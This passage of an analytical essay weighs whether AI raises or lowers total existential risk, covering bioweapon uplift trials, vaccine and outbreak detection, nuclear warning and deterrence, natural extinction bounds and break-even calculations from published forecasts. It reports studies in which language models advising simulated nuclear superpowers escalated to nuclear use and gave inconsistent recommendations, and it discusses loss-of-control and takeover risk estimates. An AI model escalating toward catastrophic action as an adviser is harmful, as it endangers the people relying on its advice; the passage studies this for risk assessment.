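One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people can't easily learn from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the laboratory trial and found that this explains only part of the gap. The models often gave wrong advice, and some participants failed because they followed it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

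The models have become more capable since the trial. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before on three of four tests of biological knowledge. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk and describes the safeguards it added for that reason.

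Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Such a laboratory makes both useful and dangerous work easier. But people built this one, prepared its materials and repaired its equipment, and its demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The demonstrations did not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

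The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected 27 percent of the people with models to finish the laboratory trial, about five times the actual figure. The virologists overestimated the most. After learning the result, the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to suppose that a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and only 5 percent without, they raised their median estimate to 0.7 percent. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in novices' success to raise the risk less than fivefold. This makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to release the pathogen, and some outbreaks would come from laboratory accidents that don't involve novices.

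These forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those figures may be too low, given how far the earlier panel underestimated the pace of progress on the virology test.

### Vaccines, detection and the slow steps of defence

AI could also help people stop a pandemic. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a task researchers usually give to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that some designs attached to their targets. A protein that attaches to a virus might block it or help a test detect it. But the same skill could help an attacker, so SecureBio examined it as part of its work on misuse.

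Designing a vaccine is already the fast part of making one. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of those eleven months went on testing and production. If AI had produced the design instantly, people would have received the vaccine at most a few days sooner. Better design could matter far more for a disease such as HIV, which nobody knows how to make a vaccine against.

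AI can speed up some of the testing, for example by choosing better candidates or analysing results faster. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw experimental data, which they would need to do reliably to help with such research. But a person's immune system takes weeks to respond to a vaccine, and rare side effects appear only after many people have received it. Factories that make 500 million doses a month would also need 16 months to produce one dose for each of eight billion people. Governments could shorten testing and production by building spare factories and agreeing on test procedures before a pandemic begins, with or without AI.

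Earlier detection would make every other defence more useful. If cases double every five days, health workers who find an outbreak 20 days earlier find it with a sixteenth as many cases. AI could look for unusual patterns in hospital records or in genetic material from wastewater. But it can find only what somebody has sampled, so a city that doesn't test its wastewater gains little from a better algorithm. Officials also have to act on the warning, and they may learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

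The danger will probably grow before these defences are ready. An attacker can get advice from a model on the day it is released, without waiting for regulatory approval or the production of billions of doses. The laboratory trial suggests that practical obstacles slow attackers down too, but automation and better models may weaken them. The safeguards in the experts' estimates are the main exception, because companies and governments could put them in place before a model is released.

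Suppose AI immediately raises the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, and defences built with AI later reduce it to 0.1 percent (an invented figure). AI then lowers the cumulative risk over fifty years only if the defences arrive within about seven years. If safeguards hold the risk at 0.4 percent in the meantime, the defences can take up to 33 years. This is the practical argument for differential technology development, which puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

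The same calculation applies to extinction only if the share of epidemics that could end humanity stays constant. Vaccines and early detection might stop nearly all ordinary outbreaks but fail against a pathogen designed to defeat them. Protective equipment and clean indoor air depend less on knowing what the pathogen is, so they may protect people better in the worst cases.

### Early warning of a nuclear attack

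AI could make a nuclear war less likely by preventing false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An AI system that quickly compared readings from many different sensors might catch such an error before it reached a national leader.

Fewer false alarms don't guarantee fewer accidental wars, because leaders may take each remaining alarm more seriously. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 0.1 percent a year. The warning system would detect any such attack, but it also raises one false alarm a decade. Each alarm then has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, that chance rises to about 9 percent.

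Now suppose that the chance of a leader launching missiles in response to an alarm is proportional to the chance that the alarm is real. False alarms are a tenth as common, but each is about nine times as likely to start a war, so the risk of accidental war falls by only 8 percent. It would fall by 90 percent if leaders responded to alarms as before, for example because they always waited for confirmation from a separate system. The reduction in risk therefore depends as much on the rules for responding to warnings as on how accurate the warnings are.

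AI could also give leaders more time to decide by speeding up analysis, but if both sides speed up their forces, each may feel that it has to act sooner. The political scientist James Johnson has argued that shorter decision times and machine reasoning that nobody can follow could both undermine deterrence.

### Second-strike forces and arms control

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and let a country retaliate. Countries protect these missiles by hiding them in submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI could help an enemy find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for faint signs of them. A country that expected to destroy all of its rival's weapons might attack in a crisis, and the rival might fire first for fear of losing them.

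An attacker would have to find nearly every launcher, since a single submarine can destroy many cities. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers, and an enemy has the same independent chance of finding each one.

| Chance of finding each launcher (%) | Chance of finding all ten (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 99 | 90 |

A moderate improvement in detection thus leaves deterrence intact, while a near-perfect system would threaten it. But the chances of finding each submarine are not independent, because a new method that reveals one may well reveal the others. This makes finding all of them more likely than the table shows. The defender can also use AI to design better decoys or predict where the enemy will search.

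Fear of a system that can find nuclear weapons could do harm before anyone has built one. A government that thinks its weapons have become easy to find might keep them ready for immediate launch, give more officers the authority to fire them or automate its retaliation. In experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, nuclear threats backed by automated systems sometimes seemed more credible because the systems left humans with less control. Automation could therefore help a state in a crisis while making an accident more likely.

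AI's ability to find weapons could also support arms control. Inspectors could use it to count missile silos and launchers in satellite images and to notice undeclared construction, which might make governments more willing to sign a treaty. It would be less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile, which a satellite can't see. Verification also conflicts with deterrence, because a system that tracks every mobile launcher to check a treaty provides the information an attacker would need to destroy them. Treaty partners might prefer occasional counts that don't reveal where each launcher is at any moment.

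### Language models in nuclear crises

Governments may also ask AI for advice during a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

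In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

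GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A test without time pressure would have made the model look much more cautious than it was.

The experiment's design gives good reason to doubt that the same models would behave this way as real advisers. The rules reward escalation, because the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. They also count an all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. Payne modelled the two states on the Cold War and told one side that its opponent had a dangerously high tolerance for risk. He also chose the accident rate, 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions, which may differ from the rate in real armed forces. With only 21 games and no human players, the experiment can't show how much more aggressive the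 models are than people.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test and got much more cautious answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models chose an action from a fixed list to recommend for a named country. The researchers asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but 8 to 23 percent of the answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening to use them or using them.

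GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. One figure counts games, each with many chances to escalate, and the other counts single answers. Even so, about 40 percent of individual choices in Payne's games were at the nuclear level, which includes alerts and other signals. Models seem to behave more aggressively in long contests they can lose than when answering single questions.

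Answers in the second experiment also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences are not necessarily bias, since some countries' real policies rely more on early nuclear threats. Telling a model that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

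Two of the models refused to cooperate with an arms control agreement in about 70 percent of cases. This may be partly because the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When the researchers let the models reject the listed options, every arms control answer that did so proposed cooperation with conditions.

Neither these questions nor Payne's games compared models with people. An earlier wargame between the United States and China did compare models with national security experts. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game included no nuclear options.

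None of these experiments measures how AI advice would change the chance of nuclear war, which also depends on whether leaders follow the advice and how good their advice would be without AI. The experiments show that a government shouldn't trust a model's advice after asking only one question. They also give some reason to expect that advice that presents nuclear threats as routine could make leaders more willing to make such threats.

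### Commitments to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed this principle for the United States and China.

After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on the broader principle of keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

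The newer agreement covers more decisions but may require less human control over them. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", short for superintelligence. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after ten seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Each country would also have difficulty checking what the other's software does.

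AI could influence what a leader believes even if humans strictly control the launch decision. It could filter the warnings that reach the leader, estimate the enemy's intentions or draw up the list of possible responses. Armed forces can adopt such tools on their own, and Jensen and colleagues report that language models are already entering defence work. Verifying arms control usually requires a treaty, which takes years to negotiate, so AI will probably influence military advice before it brings most of its benefits for arms control. Better warning systems could arrive just as early, since a country can improve its own without others' agreement.

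### How little natural extinction risk there is to remove

AI could prevent many deaths from natural disasters, but it can reduce the existential risk from them only slightly, because that risk is already tiny. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have survived to estimate how large that risk could be.

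If the extinction rate were a constant one in 870,000 a year, humans and their close ancestors would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. Any higher rate would make their survival less likely. The table shows how this upper limit on the rate changes with the length of the record and the strictness of the test.

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit on yearly risk | Limit on risk per century (%) |
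|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01 |
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1 |
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost guaranteed to be below one in 14,000 and is likely below one in 870,000. For the lower limit, they assume that earlier human species faced about the same danger as people do now.

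One objection is that any scientist will find that their own species has survived, however high the risk was, so humanity might have been very lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been high, the survivors would probably have developed science quickly and would now look back on a short history. In their simplest model, where the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step, this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be much larger if science was almost certain to develop late, for example because it always took nearly 200,000 years, but they find this implausible.

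The frequency of large natural disasters supports the low estimate. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once in 30 million years. One recent estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is far more often than the limit of one in 870,000. But such eruptions need not threaten the whole species. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past 2 million years.

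If the natural extinction risk is at the limit of one in 870,000 a year, an AI that removed all of it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by about 0.01 percentage points. If building that AI carried a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction, the AI would have to provide this protection for about 8,700 years to offset that risk. Even if the natural risk were one in 14,000 a year, this would take about 140 years. Protection from asteroids and volcanoes is therefore a very weak reason to accept a substantial risk from AI.

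AI could still greatly reduce the harm from ordinary disasters. Better forecasts of storms and floods would give people time to leave, and faster analysis of satellite images would help rescuers find survivors. These uses are likely to come early, because weather services and rescue teams can adopt them one at a time. But no flood is likely to end humanity, so even great success against floods would barely change existential risk.

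AI could even slightly raise the risk of natural disasters. If it helped engineers learn to deflect asteroids, someone could use the same technology to push one towards Earth. That would require a large space programme, so the danger is probably remote.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and air travel can now spread a natural disease much further than before. But for natural disease to pose an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or at least 870 times using the lower limit. Those conditions would then account for most of the risk.

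Man-made risks such as nuclear war can be much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower estimate implies an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 for that year, nearly 300 times the upper limit of one in 870,000 for annual natural extinction risk. An AI that halved the risk from one such crisis would reduce existential risk more than an AI that eliminated natural extinction risk for a century.

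Natural and human-made dangers can also combine. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A warning system that could distinguish an impact from an attack within minutes might do more for humanity's survival than one that predicted the next large volcanic eruption.

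## What published probability estimates imply for the net effect

Studies of pandemics and nuclear war suggest how AI might change each danger, but they don't compare those changes with the risk that AI itself destroys humanity. Several forecasters have estimated both the risk from AI and the risk from all causes together. We can use the two figures to work out how large the other risks are, and how much AI would have to reduce them to offset the risk it adds.

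### Ord's figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. He uses the broad definition of catastrophe, which includes permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

If the risks are independent, dividing the 5/6 chance of surviving all of them this century by the 9/10 chance of surviving AI gives a 92.6 percent chance of surviving the others, or a 7.4 percent risk. Even an AI that immediately removed all the other risks would raise the total over the century from 7.4 to 10 percent. At the same yearly rate, the other risks would take about 137 years to reach a combined 10 percent.

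These estimates are now several years old. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers but judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. The rise in nuclear risk hardly affects the break-even time, because the original estimate was only 1 in 1,000. Quadrupling it would shorten the break-even time from 137 years to 132. Pandemics, at 1 in 30, matter much more. But over half of the 7.4 percent comes from risks other than climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, mostly man-made dangers that Ord could not foresee or did not list separately. It's hard to say whether AI would remove a danger that nobody has identified or bring it sooner by speeding up invention.

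*The Precipice* also warns readers not to treat the numbers as precise. Their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. That is not accurate enough for the break-even calculation. If the risk from AI were 3 percent instead of 10, AI would have to remove only 39 percent of the other risks to break even within a century. Breaking even would take more than 460 years if the risk from AI were 30 percent, even if AI removed all the other risks.

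### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

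The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's median estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 as 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the estimates for AI alone as 0.38 and 3 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these estimates exclude a takeover that most people survive.

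| Estimate | AI (%) | All causes (%) | Other risks (%) | Share of other risks AI must remove to break even within the period | Years to break even if AI removes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, next 100 years | 10 | 16.7 | 7.4 | More than all | 137 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.62 | 61% | 48 |
| Experts, by 2100 | 3 | 6 | 3.1 | 97% | 76 |

Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but the ratio of AI risk to all other risks differs much less, at 1.35 in Ord's figures and 0.61 in the superforecasters'. When risks are small, this ratio is roughly the share of the other risks that AI must remove to offset its own, so a forecaster's general optimism or pessimism mostly cancels out. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

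The same reasoning applies to the effects of question wording. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a million-fold. Nobody knows how much of this effect would appear among experts. But if the wording changes the estimates for AI and for other risks by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same.

All three ratios are close to 1, so a small error in the estimates can reverse the answer. If the experts' total were 7 percent instead of 6, AI would need to remove 72 percent of the other risks to break even, rather than 97 percent. If the total were 5.9 percent, AI could not break even by 2100. The experts' figures also come from different groups. The 3 percent is the median of 29 AI experts, and the 6 percent is the median across experts in several fields.

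The superforecasters' figures have a bigger problem. The institute asked about total risk separately, and subtracting AI risk from that total leaves 0.62 percent, but the medians for nuclear war, engineered and natural pathogens, and other natural disasters add up to only 0.09 percent. Some of the gap may be risk from dangers that weren't on the list, and some may arise because medians don't have to add up. If 0.09 percent is nearer the truth, AI could not offset the risk it adds by 2100, because even removing every other risk would take about 330 years to do so.

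### Forecasts that assume advanced AI arrives

An ordinary forecast of AI risk averages over all futures, including those in which nobody builds very advanced AI. Someone deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if it is built, which is higher.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Both new figures are larger than the other risks in the table, so by either group's estimates, AI would add more risk by 2100 than it could remove. This assumes that participants' estimates of the other risks would stay the same if AGI arrived by 2070, which the institute didn't ask about.

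The conditional figures now deserve more weight, because AI has advanced faster than either group expected. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions that already had answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

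The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the short-run results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

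The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a smaller project that brought together 22 people from the two extremes. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. If the other risks total 0.62 percent, then on the sceptics' estimate AI would lower total risk by removing just a fifth of them. On the concerned group's estimate, AI could lower total risk by 2100 only if the other risks were above 20 percent, which is more than Ord's figure for all causes including AI.

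### Rapid and slow progress in the 2026 forecasts

The most useful recent figures compare two AI development paths. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

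The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent, which leaves about 5.6 percent for all other causes.

The published summary gives no total for the slow scenario. Experts attributed roughly 30 percent of catastrophic risk in that scenario to AI, so an AI risk of 2 percent implies a total of about 7 percent, with about 5 percent from other risks. On these figures, rapid progress roughly doubles the total and does not reduce the other risks. This comparison is much closer to a direct estimate of the net effect than Ord's numbers or the tournament's, because a forecast for "any cause" should already account for any protection the forecasters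 expect from AI.

It is still not an estimate of net existential risk, because a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought that nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill that many people by 2100, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. If the 2026 panel sees the risks the same way, AI's share of extinction risk is even larger than its share of catastrophic risk.

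The two scenarios may also differ in more than the speed of AI. For example, a hostile race between governments could both speed up AI and make war more likely, in which case some of the extra risk would come from the hostility. But in explaining the extra risk, both the optimistic and the pessimistic forecasters wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

### Estimates that cover AI alone

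Many of the best-known estimates leave out risks other than AI. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers, without setting a time limit, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 respondents.

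If we use Ord's figure of 7.4 percent for the other risks, an AI with a 5 percent risk, the researchers' median estimate, would have to eliminate about two thirds of that 7.4 percent to break even within a century. An AI with a 16.2 percent risk, their mean estimate, could not break even in that time even by eliminating all the other risks. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

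*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports answers to the same question from 241 models by 33 developers. It includes only their answers about AI, so it has the same gap. Models also learn from what people write, so their agreement with a common human estimate is weak extra evidence for that estimate.

In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to confident claims that AI will make the world safer, which also depend on a judgment about the size of the risk. *Is it so much to ask* finds no reliable combined forecast of existential risk, partly because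 there is little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods can do so over long ones.

### The missing estimate of a world without AI

Forecasters usually estimate risks for the future they expect, which includes AI, but the calculations so far have treated their figures for other risks as the danger humanity would face without AI. Ord's pandemic estimate, for example, covers a century in which he thinks advanced AI may well arrive. Some forecasters say which future they mean. In Samotsvety (2024), a set of forecasts by a group with a strong record, one member attached the condition "If no ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to an estimate based mostly on a conflict between China and Taiwan.

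If the published figures already include AI's effect on other risks, AI lowers total risk only if the total would have been higher without it. With Ord's numbers, the risk in a world without AI would have to be above 16.7 percent a century, so AI would have to cut the other risks by 56 percent, to 7.4 percent. The required reduction is 48 percent for the tournament's experts and 38 percent for the superforecasters.

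| | Reduction needed if the figures describe a world without AI (%) | Reduction needed if they describe a world with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | More than 100 | 56 |
| Experts | 97 | 48 |
| Superforecasters | 61 | 38 |

The second column requires the forecasters to have thought that other risks would be much higher without AI, but none of them gave a figure for that case. A survey could fill the gap by asking the same people to estimate total risk by 2100 if governments permanently prevented advanced AI and if they did not.

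### Disasters that belong under two headings

Forecasters may count a pandemic that AI helped to cause under AI, under pandemics, under both or under neither. The risk from such cases could be as large as the risk from loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from May 2023, starts from predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus that imply a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (a 38 percent chance of any such catastrophe, times a 46 percent chance that AI is the cause). Dividing by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The essay then estimates, by judgment, how likely each kind of catastrophe is to be permanent, and arrives at a 5.7 percent existential risk from loss of control and 6.0 percent from everything else that AI might cause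 or worsen, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Combining these figures with Ord's is rough, but it shows how much the result depends on which risks we attribute to AI. If AI's own risk is 5.7 percent and the other risks without AI total 7.4 percent, AI would have to remove about three quarters of those other risks to leave total risk unchanged within a century. If we also attribute the 6.0 percent to AI, its risk exceeds all the others combined, so AI would raise the total even if it eliminated them. An analyst who leaves the 6.0 percent out of both sides of the comparison could wrongly conclude that AI lowers the total.

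Published lists often mix the two definitions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent in a passage about extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But Amodei was describing a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", and his range includes harm from people, organisations and states as well as faults in the model. Adding a separate figure for AI-assisted bioterrorism to his range would count the same attacks twice.

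Overlap between categories is a bigger problem in long lists of risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to be catastrophic within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. They can't be independent, since a single cyberattack could fall under several categories. The study also counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far below extinction. RAND (2024), in an assessment for the US government, considered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes over thirty years. Anyone adding up those risks has to decide first whether to count a pandemic caused with AI's help under AI or under pandemics.

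Labeling a catastrophe as AI-related can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. The 2026 panel attributed about 67 percent of catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario. Some of its members argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If generals used AI tools to plan a nuclear war that would have happened anyway, calling the war AI-related would raise AI's share of the risk without adding any danger. The change in total risk is therefore better evidence of AI's net effect than AI's share is.

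### When the other risks rise or fall

Ord's break-even time of 137 years is longer than the century the estimates cover, so it depends on how the other risks change after that century. If those risks still total 7.4 percent in the first century, but the yearly hazard halves every fifty years as countries improve their defences, their total over all time is only 9.8 percent. An AI with a one-off risk of 10 percent then never breaks even. If the hazard instead doubles every fifty years, with the same first-century total, the break-even time is 118 years.

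The relative sizes of the risks also matter, because AI may be better at preventing some disasters than others. The risk from nuclear war is a hundredth of the risk from AI in Ord's estimates, but about a fifth in the superforecasters'. An AI that made nuclear war impossible would therefore offset about 1 percent of AI risk on Ord's estimates and nearly 20 percent on the superforecasters'.

### The public positions

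In a column carried by the Bangkok Post (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI is more likely to lower net existential risk than to raise it. He reasons that humanity already faces serious dangers, that limiting them requires better science, and that AI can improve science. He accepts that AI may help terrorists make a bioweapon, but replies that the internet already does and that AI may also help develop defences and cures. He admits that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk.

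The argument is strongest for someone who thinks AI's own risk is small. Cowen says that AI is no more dangerous than many other threats, including supervolcanoes and asteroids, but Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all put AI first among the risks they estimated. With the superforecasters' original figures, Cowen's conclusion could still be right if AI removed most of the other risk, but with Ord's, it can't be right within this century unless the risk without AI would be much higher than 7.4 percent.

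Cowen also points out that financial markets don't appear to be pricing in doom, and that few pessimists bet on it. Prices do suggest that most traders don't expect a disaster soon. But traders have little to gain from betting correctly on extinction, and the 2026 panel's 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe covers more than seventy years. In any case, low prices for disaster insurance would be evidence about the size of the risk, not about whether AI adds to it.

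Cowen also argues that nobody is going to stop AI, so people should ask how to make it safer. If he is right, comparing AI with no AI has little practical use, and the choice is between faster and slower or better and worse ways of building it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Those researchers may still agree with Cowen about whether AI is safer than no AI.

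Leaders of AI companies often talk about the good AI could do, but believing in large benefits is different from believing that AI lowers existential risk. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is for what might go wrong, with nothing subtracted for the disasters AI might prevent. Someone could accept that range and still want to build AI for its medical and economic benefits.

Others expect AI to raise some risks before it lowers them. Ord argues that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that language models increase the number who could, which makes it more likely that someone has both the ability and the motive. Ord expects the risk from bioterrorism to rise unless developers remove these abilities from the models. Defences that need testing, production or installation would probably come later.

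This order of events matters more if AI's own risk is small. Suppose AI triples Ord's pandemic risk for twenty years and only then removes all the other risks. The break-even time rises from 137 to about 175 years if AI's own risk is 10 percent, but from 13 to 51 years, almost four times as long, if it is 1 percent. People who think AI's own risk is low therefore have the most reason to care whether protection against pandemics arrives before the means to cause them.
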